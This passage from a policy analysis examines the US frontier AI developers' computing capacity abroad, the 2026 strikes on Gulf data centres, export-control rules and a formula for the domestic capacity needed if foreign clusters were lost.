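| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

These projects are firmer than most announcements, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers announced projects more broadly and counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW proposed since 2021. North America accounted for 80% of the planned power in the 2025 proposals. If companies built everything proposed that year, most of the new capacity would still be at home. But the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts, which would need their own power supply built first.

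### Who uses the capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's running computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together were probably using less than half. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave an estimate for each company. The shares in the last column assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

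| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. If only 12 million were running, the share would be 51%, so whether the five used less than half depends on how long companies take to install their chips.

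The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year while its power capacity tripled. The figure leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, which could add about 25%.

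The main uncertainty about the computing capacity of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, is how the parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's capacity, more than any other company. About half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other products. At Meta, outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that the systems that choose posts and advertisements used about as much computing as frontier AI did.

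All these figures include computing capacity used for inference as well as for research and training. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between inference and research and training in 2025, after using more of it for research and training in 2024. An even split would leave about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, nearly twice the 450,000 that would support one run the size of Grok 4 each year. The number of those 870,000 located in the United States is not public.

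If frontier developers lost computing capacity abroad, the obvious place to look for replacements would be the chips they do not already use. Those chips run smaller companies' models, freely available models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, recommendation systems and scientific software. Developers can also rent whole clusters from other companies. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Until then, SpaceXAI had used most of that capacity itself.

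This pool may shrink. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of the year. Epoch AI calculates, as an illustration, that if the two companies start with 20% of world capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Well before then, replacing a lost cluster would mean taking chips from another frontier developer or from paying customers.

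### Clusters abroad

American companies have many foreign projects, but few of the large ones with a known American user are running. The table's power figures for Indonesia and Portugal are rough conversions from chip capacity, based on the 0.8 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the Malaysian site.

| Country and site | American company involved | Running | Projected or announced | Known workload |
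|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Stargate UAE | OpenAI (user) | None confirmed | 200 MW in December 2026, 1 GW in early 2028 | Serving users in the region |
| Malaysia: DayOne Nusajaya | None identified | 473 MW, 584,000 H100-equivalents | No further growth projected | Unknown |
| Indonesia: Oracle Batam | Oracle (owner) | 84,000 H100-equivalents, about 65–125 MW | None listed | Unknown |
| Portugal: Start Campus Sines | Microsoft (user) | 32,000 H100-equivalents, about 25–50 MW | 470,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027 | Unknown |
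| Finland | Google | Not known | $15 billion of investment | Unknown |
| Canada | Meta and Anthropic | None | Proposals | Unknown |

The Emirati project, which the US and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025, has the largest plans. The U.S. Department of Commerce described it as a 1 GW data centre within a 5 GW campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). Everything beyond the first phase is still only planned.

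Reports disagree about how close the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is to completion. In October 2026, Zanon found its progress unclear, while El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported it almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company who insisted that work had never stopped. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists no running capacity and projects that the first phase will open in December 2026 with 253,000 H100-equivalents. But its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, so the projection is based on the pace of construction at that time and a comparison with a similar site nearby.

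Chip supply could slow the later phases. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements would allow G42 or Oracle about 100,000 leading chips a year. The first phase would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to hold the equivalent of 2 million H100s, which would require much faster chips or a higher export limit.

OpenAI presented its Stargate data center in the UAE mainly as a way to serve customers. It would provide computing capacity to users within 2,000 miles, according to the company's statement in Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* (2025). This suggests the site would be used for inference, but the statement does not rule out training, and the first phase alone would have enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

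The Malaysian site is larger than any site operating abroad with a known American user, and its purpose is unclear. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* gives no user and lists the chip owner as unknown. About half of the capacity is inferred from construction progress, since the latest image, from March 2026, showed four of the buildings unfinished.

The Malaysian, Indonesian and Portuguese sites together have 700,000 H100-equivalents, but the customs estimate suggests that far more capacity exists outside the United States and China. If the United States has 72% of the world's chips and China has 10%, the other 18% is 3.6 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The three sites would make up about a fifth of that, and a smaller share of the larger total for 2026. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centres, including ordinary cloud regions such as Amazon's in Bahrain, where outsiders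 cannot see who rents the machines.

Estimating how much of this capacity American companies run requires older data. Richardson and colleagues found that they operate about half of it by investment value. If the same share applies to computing capacity, American companies would run 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total. Frontier developers would use only part of this, since the same data centres also serve banks, shops and governments.

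The largest gap in the public evidence is how much frontier training takes place abroad. Developers do not publish a breakdown by country, and those that rent from cloud companies can run jobs in foreign data centres without announcing it. The available evidence suggests that the largest runs take place at home. Every site that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024 is in the United States. The sites operating in Indonesia and Portugal together have 116,000 H100-equivalents, too few for a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's at typical utilisation.

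The case is weaker for experiments and reinforcement learning attempts, which do not need a large cluster. A developer could run a tenth or even a third of this work abroad, and no one could tell from where its largest clusters are.

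## How overseas clusters can be lost

American developers could lose the capacity they use abroad in several ways, which differ in how fast work stops and in what the developer gets back. Brookings sorts the security risks to foreign AI data centres into four classes:

- compromise of the site, through theft of model weights, sabotage, or hidden access for spying or tampering
- foreign jurisdiction, because a host government can use its laws to make a company disclose data or change its operations
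- long-term dependency, because moving a data centre is so expensive that the host gains leverage in later disputes
- physical vulnerability to attack

None of these classes covers a decision by the US government to withdraw permission for the chips. Brookings adds that the severity of each risk depends on who operates the site, what work it does and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. The risks to a Finnish cluster used to answer customers' questions therefore differ in severity from those to a Gulf cluster used to train an unreleased model, even if both hold the same chips.

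In the table, only the rows marked as having happened rest on events. The others are scenarios, and their durations are judgements.

| Cause | What stops, and how fast | For how long | Chips | Data and weights held only there | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military attack | All work in the damaged building, at once | Months or longer | Some damaged or destroyed | Possibly gone for good | Happened in 2026 |
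| Seizure or pressure by the host | Some or all work, within hours or months | Until the dispute ends | Intact, under the host's control | Intact, possibly exposed | Scenario |
| Loss of a US export licence | New deliveries, from a set date | Until renewal | Intact | Intact | Scenario; one permission expires in April 2027 |
| Power failure | All work, within seconds | Hours to months | Usually intact | Usually intact | Happened in 2026, as part of the attacks |
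| Cut cables | Contact with other sites, at once | Until repair | Intact | Intact but out of reach | Threatened |
| Theft or breach | Sensitive work, from discovery | Until the operator can trust the site again | Usually intact | Copied or altered | Scenario |

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones, many of them at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had three availability zones in the UAE and three in Bahrain. An availability zone is one or more data centres, and zones in the same AWS region back each other up.

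At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one of the Emirati zones and started a fire, according to AWS's event log (2026). The fire brigade cut the power, including the backup generators, and the zone went down. About 17 hours later a second Emirati zone lost power, and within minutes AWS was also investigating a failure in Bahrain. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that this was apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscaler's data centre.

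Losing two zones did much more damage than losing one. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it worked normally after the first strike. Once the second zone failed, customers had trouble reading and writing data. Those with machines in the third zone could keep them running but could not start new ones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that zones back each other up in a local failure such as a fire or a power cut. Such accidents rarely hit two buildings at once, but an attacker can hit several.

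On 2 March, engineers at the software company Kong tried to move services from the UAE to the neighbouring region in Bahrain, but critical AWS services there were not responding either (Kong incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026).

AWS at first expected to recover within hours. A day later it expected to need at least another day, and on 30 April it said recovery would take "several months". For comparison, AWS fixed an ordinary technical fault in a Tokyo zone in under six hours in November.

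Amazon Web Services (AWS) outages in Bahrain got worse after the first strike. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports two disruptions there in March, then damage to another zone in April that brought down the whole region. MongoDB, a database company that rents AWS machines, recorded in its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) on 1 April that its customers' databases in Bahrain no longer worked and that nobody could move them or restore them from backups there.

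On 15 September AWS said that it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain, or only in the Emirati zone that the first strike had hit. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and replacing damaged equipment, and it promised to report next on Bahrain in early 2027. In mid-November, more than eight months after the strikes, its status page still listed both regions as disrupted.

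Most customers still kept their data. In Bahrain, they had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the region, and AWS had urged them to leave. MongoDB expected little or no effect on customers who already had copies in other regions. Likewise, a developer training a model would lose little if it had a recent checkpoint in another country, but could lose weeks of work if its only checkpoints were in the building.

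AWS has not said how many servers it lost, so the case cannot be used to estimate how many chips survive a strike. The damaged sites were also ordinary cloud facilities, which makes them an imperfect guide to AI clusters. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* points out that AI data centres tend to be far larger and therefore easier to hit. They cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt with their servers, or about $10 billion for a 200 MW cluster.

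Defences can lower the risk, but Brookings doubts that they are reliable. Reinforced buildings, underground halls, jammers and air defence are expensive, and a long campaign of cheap drones could still get through or knock out the off-site power supply. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, by the Wall Street Journal's count, and two direct hits crippled Amazon's cloud region there.

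### The redesign of the UAE campus

The original plan put the G42-led 5 GW campus on a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is the campus's first phase. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

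In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cited six anonymous people familiar with the project. Four said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some of it underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection.

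None of this was final. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a new plan, or how it would affect costs and deadlines.

Spreading computing across several sites costs more, mainly because the sites cannot share equipment. Zanon, in The National, notes that every additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. On one campus, for example, a spare 200 MW generator can replace any unit that fails, while five separate sites need five spares. Each site also needs guards and air defence. Building underground raises the cost further. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) gives a cost of over $2,000 per square foot in the United States.

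Zanon also warns that splitting a cluster can slow a large training run. Dedicated fibre, as in Epoch AI's 23-site design, could keep the slowdown small. Serving users doesn't require such links, so dispersal would reduce performance only slightly if Stargate UAE mostly serves users, the use OpenAI has announced.

Despite the war, construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf as of late October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Insurance had become much more expensive, and worldwide equipment shortages or the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed some projects. Mediafax's *Nu doar rafinăriile sunt bombardate*, a Romanian summary of CNN reporting, adds that some insurers now refuse to cover data centres in high-risk regions. It also reports that the United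 States struck a data centre in Iran, so both sides have targeted data centres.

Companies' commitments are harder to assess than progress on construction sites. OpenAI was to take a fifth of the UAE campus, but in September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had still not signed a lease. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress". Epoch AI judged in April that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide expansion of computing, though it could slow construction and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI.

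### Seizure or pressure by the host state

A host government controls the land, the electricity and the border. It could cut the power, keep American staff out, order the operator to stop certain work or take over the building. Cutting the power would take minutes, while a legal order might take months. The chips would survive in every case, but the developer could no longer use them. The model weights would also remain on the cluster unless the developer erased them in time, though encryption might keep the host from reading them.

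There is no reported case of a government seizing an American frontier cluster. Brookings is more concerned about gradual pressure. If American developers came to depend on clusters in one country, its government could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute without touching the machines, since everyone would know how expensive leaving would be. Brookings compares this dependence, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips.

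A third country could also end a project without attacking it, by pressuring the host to withdraw its support. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who cooperate with AI firms that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. According to EnterpriseAM, he told governments and companies in the region to give such firms "No finance, equity, land, and energy".

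Local law also affects what a developer can save when it loses a cluster. The UAE generally requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, and a company that follows such a rule strictly has no backup abroad if its data centre is destroyed. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that the authorities let some organisations move data out after the March strikes. A frontier developer would be safer securing the right to export checkpoints before the first run starts.

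Host governments can promise in advance not to enter a data centre without permission. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. EnterpriseAM describes Emirati interest in similar "digital embassies", although no Gulf state has one yet. An American developer could ask a host for a similar guarantee, which would help against routine demands for access but much less against a government willing to break its promise.

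### Permission from Washington

Foreign clusters also depend on American export rules. The clearest example is the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that took effect on 10 July 2026.

The rule moves the UAE into a more favoured group of countries but keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent there. It then exempts shipments if the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

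- Emirati government agencies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries

Only the approval of G42 and Core42 has an end date. It expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. The rule does not define the phrase. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, says it could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the firms.

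The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. If they met these deadlines, an application made on the last day would leave a gap of about five weeks. The decision is at the government's discretion.

A lapse would stop growth, but chips already in place could presumably keep running, and their data and weights would be safe, because the rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within the UAE. On Epoch AI's projected schedule, up to four-fifths of Stargate UAE's planned capacity would still be missing when G42's permission runs out. OpenAI's own approval has no end date, but the recipient and every end user must qualify, so it would not help much if G42, the probable owner of the chips, had lost its approval. Oracle, another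 partner in the project, is also on the list and could take delivery instead. Anthropic is not on the list, so chips for a cluster that it wanted to use in the UAE would need a licence or a new approval.

Saudi Arabia's position is weaker because it has an ordinary licence, which the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. Park says the licence "may be ephemeral".

The same rule shows that allied countries also depend on American permission. US regulations already require a licence for certain advanced chips worldwide, but under guidance issued in May 2025 and May 2026, BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in some of them. Most European sites receive chips freely because BIS has chosen not to enforce the requirement for them. BIS could reverse this quickly. It made the July rule without advance notice or public comment, under an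 exemption for export controls, and the rule took effect four days before it was published.

### Power, water and cables

A cluster can fail even if its buildings are undamaged. It needs continuous power, and Brookings notes that the loss of transformers, generators or cooling can take a large site offline. The UAE is building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres, according to Zanon. The plant will make power available sooner, but it is another target in an area Iran has already attacked.

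A training run stops within seconds of a power failure. If the system saves a checkpoint about every half hour, as Meta's does, the developer loses at most about half an hour of computation, plus the time until the power returns. Chips and storage normally survive. The outage may last hours if a switch has failed, or many months if the operator has to replace large transformers.

Data centres in the Gulf are particularly vulnerable to losing their cooling water, because much of the region's fresh water comes from desalination plants. *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) lists attacks on these plants among the risks to data centres, and quotes an analyst who says that protection had previously focused on cyberattacks. Losing water would probably stop a site more slowly than losing power, because operators can use stored water and reduce the load.

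Undersea cables have so far been threatened, but not hit in any reported attack on AI sites. In October, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, relayed a warning that further American attacks could put undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities at risk.

A cluster that lost its international cables but still had power could continue an independent training run, perhaps for days, and serve users in the same country. It could not take part in training with clusters elsewhere, and the developer could not supervise it remotely or collect the results. Even a weak backup connection of 1 gigabit per second could carry a 28-terabyte checkpoint out of the country in about two and a half days.

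### Theft and breach

A security breach can make a site unusable for frontier work even if every machine in it still runs. If a model's weights are stolen, the developer still has the model but permanently loses exclusive possession of it. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 4 terabytes, and a thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in less than an hour.

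Tampering would be harder to deal with. According to Brookings, it includes hidden access that lets an intruder watch or manipulate an AI system. A developer that found signs of this would have to go back to a checkpoint saved before the intrusion, since the intruder might have altered later ones, and then check or replace the hardware. No public case shows how long this would take at a large foreign cluster. In the meantime, the site could still run models whose weights are already public, so the country would have almost as many working chips but less capacity for frontier training.

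This risk depends heavily on who runs the data centre, because the operator can in theory see what happens inside. Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla, described this to EnterpriseAM as a "panopticon effect". An American developer has more control over staff and equipment when an American cloud company runs the building than when a foreign firm does. Thieves may also want the chips themselves. Brookings notes that single GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while the much larger WSE-3 from Cerebras, an American chip maker, is harder to steal.

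### Several hosts instead of one

Supporters of building abroad reply that a company need not put everything in one dangerous place. After the March strikes, investors and analysts told Semafor that businesses would spread their data over more locations and that Europe stood to gain. Only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres had been affected, and companies had rerouted the major workloads. G42 itself had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. These observations date from 19 March, before Amazon lost its whole Bahrain region. That loss still supports spreading out, because the customers who had done so kept working.

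Suppose a developer divides its foreign capacity equally among four countries, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming unusable in a given year. The chance of losing all four is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, compared with 1 in 20 if all the capacity were in one country. The average loss is 5% of the foreign capacity in both cases, but the chance of losing at least one site rises from 5% to 18.5%. Spreading out thus replaces a rare, very large loss with smaller, more frequent ones, which a developer can more easily cover with spare chips.

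The weak point is the assumption of independence. If c is the yearly chance of an event that closes every site at once, p the chance for each country separately and n the number of countries, then:

chance of losing everything = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If c is just 1%, the chance of losing all four sites is also about 1%, roughly 1,600 times what it would be if the risks were independent. Adding more countries then barely helps. The UAE and Bahrain shared such a risk because the same enemy could reach both in the same war. Finland, Canada and Portugal have no obvious common enemy nearby, and their governments are unlikely to turn on American companies together. Choosing stable allies that are far apart therefore makes both c and p much smaller.

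All of those allies, however, depend on decisions in Washington. The tax that Trump threatened in November, or a decision to enforce the worldwide licence requirement, could affect a site in Finland as much as one in Abu Dhabi. Either would leave the existing chips intact, and companies would probably have some warning. A developer with clusters in several stable countries is very unlikely to lose all of them to sudden physical causes. Gradual loss through American policy is a more plausible way for it to end up with only domestic capacity.

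## How much domestic capacity would be enough

Whether the overseas clusters become unavailable overnight or over several years, their work has to move to the United States or stop. How much domestic capacity that work needs depends on what counts as enough, and there are at least four reasonable standards.

### Four standards

The government could require companies to keep a minimum share of their computing capacity in the United States. A share is easy to write into a rule and check against a company's inventory, and it stays current as the industry grows. As far as the public record shows, it is the only one of the four standards that the government has tried.

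An absolute amount, in gigawatts or H100-equivalents, describes the need better than a percentage does, because a training run takes a certain number of chips. But a fixed amount goes out of date quickly. Ten million H100-equivalents were half the computing capacity of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and will be about 19% by the end of 2026 if sales follow their trend.

A more modest goal is enough capacity for developers to finish the training runs already under way. If five developers were each running one the size of Grok 4's at the same time, they would need about 825,000 H100-equivalents in total. The United States had about 11.5 million running at the end of 2025, assuming it had 72% of the world total of 16 million, so 7% of its chips would have been enough. The country would almost always meet this standard, but the standard leaves out the experiments that take up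 most research computing and that the next model depends on.

The last standard is a maximum delay, such as requiring that American developers regain their former capacity within three months of losing every foreign cluster. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. If the cost builds up evenly, a three-month delay would cost about $125 million. That figure covers only the returns on one data centre, not any loss to the country if its developers fall behind foreign ones.

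### The 50% floor of January 2025

The Biden administration wrote a minimum share into its AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued days before leaving office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then created several ways to avoid applying for one each time. The most generous was a status called "universal validated end user". A company that had it could fill data centres in most of the world, but had to accept limits on where its chips stood. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets three such limits:

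| Location of the chips | Highest share of the company's AI computing power | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | US companies with universal status |
| Outside the United States and 18 listed allies | 25% | All companies with universal status |
| Any one country not on the list | 7% | All companies with universal status |

A US company with this status therefore had to keep at least half its capacity in the United States, and at least 75% in the United States and the listed allies combined. The allies included Canada, Britain, Japan, Finland and Taiwan. No ally had a separate limit, so a company could have put the other half of its capacity in just one of them. The percentages were shares of the combined peak speed of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Companies had to report their chips twice a year.

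The 50% floor bound only companies that chose to apply for universal status. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the owner of the chips had to apply, and that only companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally could do so. In practice this meant mainly Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The floor would have affected OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, only through their cloud providers. An American company that built only at home and in the listed countries could use a separate exemption with no floor.

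The rule also barred companies with validated status from training a controlled model, even in part, outside the United States and the listed allies without permission from BIS. Frontier training in Canada or Taiwan, both listed allies, remained legal. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the rule's threshold for the frontier as 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimated total for Grok 4. Companies could still run finished models in other countries, and could fine-tune them there (adapt them with further training) using up to 25% of the original computation.

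The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology" and argued that Universal status would let trusted companies expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) stressed that people could misuse advanced models to help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. It also cited a 2018 law that treats technological leadership as part of national security.

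The White House described the 7% limit but not the 50% floor, and gave no reason for either level, so outside analysts had to infer the floor's purpose. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* concluded that the floor would help the United States remain the "nexus for frontier model training". The reasons offered are all for limiting what goes abroad, and they do not help to work out how much capacity the country would need if the foreign sites closed.

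The floor had no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025), its press release, argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

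The rule remained in place for another year and a half. In May 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, described the press release in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) as announcing a planned rescission. BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of its new rule on Chinese companies' access to computing abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's statement in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

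According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also abolished the validated status for data centres, which had included the floor. It replaced the worldwide licence requirement with controls on particular countries and uses. Most European sites are therefore somewhat less exposed to US export restrictions than they were before November. The US government would now have to write a new rule to block ordinary chip shipments to Finland, instead of starting to enforce an existing one.

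### Why a share guarantees little

American companies as a group would have met the floor easily. If they run about half of the capacity outside the United States and China, as older investment data suggest, only about 11% of their capacity is abroad.

The share of a company's capacity located at home would have given the government little information about whether training could continue. A company with 80 units of capacity at home and 20 abroad has a home share of 80%. If an attack destroys the foreign units, its home share rises to 100%, but it can do a fifth less work. A company can also raise its home share by cancelling foreign projects, which adds no capacity at home.

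A 'domestic share' also doesn't measure how much capacity a developer has at home. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, all of them in Ohio, has a domestic share of 100% but could not complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It could have kept half of them abroad and still had enough at home for 15 such runs at once. Even the 7% limit would have let Google put 350,000 in the UAE, enough for two such runs.

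Because the rule counted chips by owner, it would also have missed how much companies that rent chips depend on foreign ones. Oracle could have met the floor with chips in Texas that served banks and shops while it rented all its foreign chips to OpenAI. The floor did not require the domestic chips to be available for training, linked into large clusters or even switched on.

### The capacity condition

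It is more useful to start from the work that domestic chips would have to do after a loss. Training can continue without foreign help if:

D ≥ T + I + s × λ × J

All the quantities of computing are in the same unit, such as H100-equivalents:

- D is the domestic capacity that American developers can use.
- T is all their training and research, wherever they do it now.
- I is the inference they already serve from the United States.
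- J is the inference they serve from abroad.
- λ (lambda) is the share of J that they lose, from 0 to 1.
- s is the part of that loss that they must replace from home, also from 0 to 1.

Training and research count in full, because the aim is to continue them without any foreign site. Foreign inference counts only in part, because some customers could wait or accept a smaller model, and others could not legally send their data to a server in Texas. Choosing s therefore requires judging which customers matter, and no one has measured it.

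λ depends on how the capacity is lost. If attacks or seizures close every foreign site, λ is 1. If the US government stops new shipments, the installed chips keep running and λ starts near 0. A foreign operator can also put installed chips at risk by its choice of customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit.

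Suppose that T is 40 units, I is 35 and J is 20. Developers lose all their foreign capacity (λ = 1) and must replace half of it (s = 0.5). The requirement is:

40 + 35 + 0.5 × 1 × 20 = 85

If the United States has only 80 units, developers are 5 short. They can take those 5 from customers at home, cutting domestic inference by 5/35, or 14%. Or they can wait for new chips. If capacity doubles every nine months, it grows from 80 to 85 in about three and a half weeks. Until then, developers could replace only 5 of the 20 units of foreign inference, rather than the 10 they wanted.

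Waiting for more capacity will close the gap only if demand doesn't grow. If training and inference grow as fast as capacity, the gap stays at about 6% of the requirement, and someone has to make do with less computing power.

The result depends heavily on s and λ:

| Event | λ | s | Units required | Balance with 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign sites lost, none of their inference replaced | 1 | 0 | 75 | 5 spare |
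| All foreign sites lost, half replaced | 1 | 0.5 | 85 | 5 short |
| All foreign sites lost, everything replaced | 1 | 1 | 95 | 15 short |
| One of four equal host countries lost, everything replaced | 0.25 | 1 | 80 | Exactly enough |

Real figures allow only a rough estimate. The five best-equipped frontier developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This estimate assumes that they all used half of their capacity for training and research, as OpenAI did, and that 11% of the total was abroad, which leaves about 5.4 million at home. If the foreign chips did only inference, and developers had to replace half of that foreign capacity at home, they would have needed 5.8 million there, or 6% more than they had. If the foreign chips did only training and research, all of that work would have had to come home, and developers would have needed the full 6.1 million, or 12.5%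 more.

Both assumptions are weak because no developer publishes a breakdown by country and the 11% comes from data on all kinds of cloud business. The estimate is still useful for showing roughly how large the shortfall is: a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents, less than the largest American sites hold.

A plan that meets the condition exactly leaves no room for repairs, forecasting errors or a second loss. Adding a reserve margin, m, covers these:

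D ≥ (1 + m) × (T + I + s × λ × J)

With the illustrative figures, a 10% margin raises the requirement from 85 to 93.5 units, and a 20% margin raises it to 102. Keeping chips idle to provide this margin is expensive. At the Wall Street Journal's figure of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, leaving a tenth of a 10 GW fleet unused would tie up at least $50 billion. A developer can get similar protection by running work that it is willing to stop at short notice, such as low-priority experiments, as long as it leaves that work out of T.

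### Turning a loss into months

A shortfall of 6% or 12.5% is hard to judge without knowing how fast capacity grows. In an industry that doubles in size within a year, companies replace such a loss quickly, while in a stagnant one they might never do so. The equivalent delay takes this into account. If x is the share of capacity lost and d is the doubling time, then:

equivalent delay = d × log₂(1 / (1 − x))

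The formula follows from exponential growth. A fleet with capacity C grows to C × 2^(t/d) after t months. After a loss it starts again from (1 − x) × C, so it is back at C when (1 − x) × 2^(t/d) = 1. Solving for t gives the delay. Developers can keep working during this time with their remaining chips.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, which gives a slightly cautious value for d. Strictly, d should be the doubling time of the installed stock, which was about 7.6 months in 2025, when the stock roughly tripled.

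At most 18% of the world's capacity is outside the United States and China, on Epoch AI's customs estimate. Losing all of it would cost:

9 × log₂(1 / 0.82) ≈ 2.6 months

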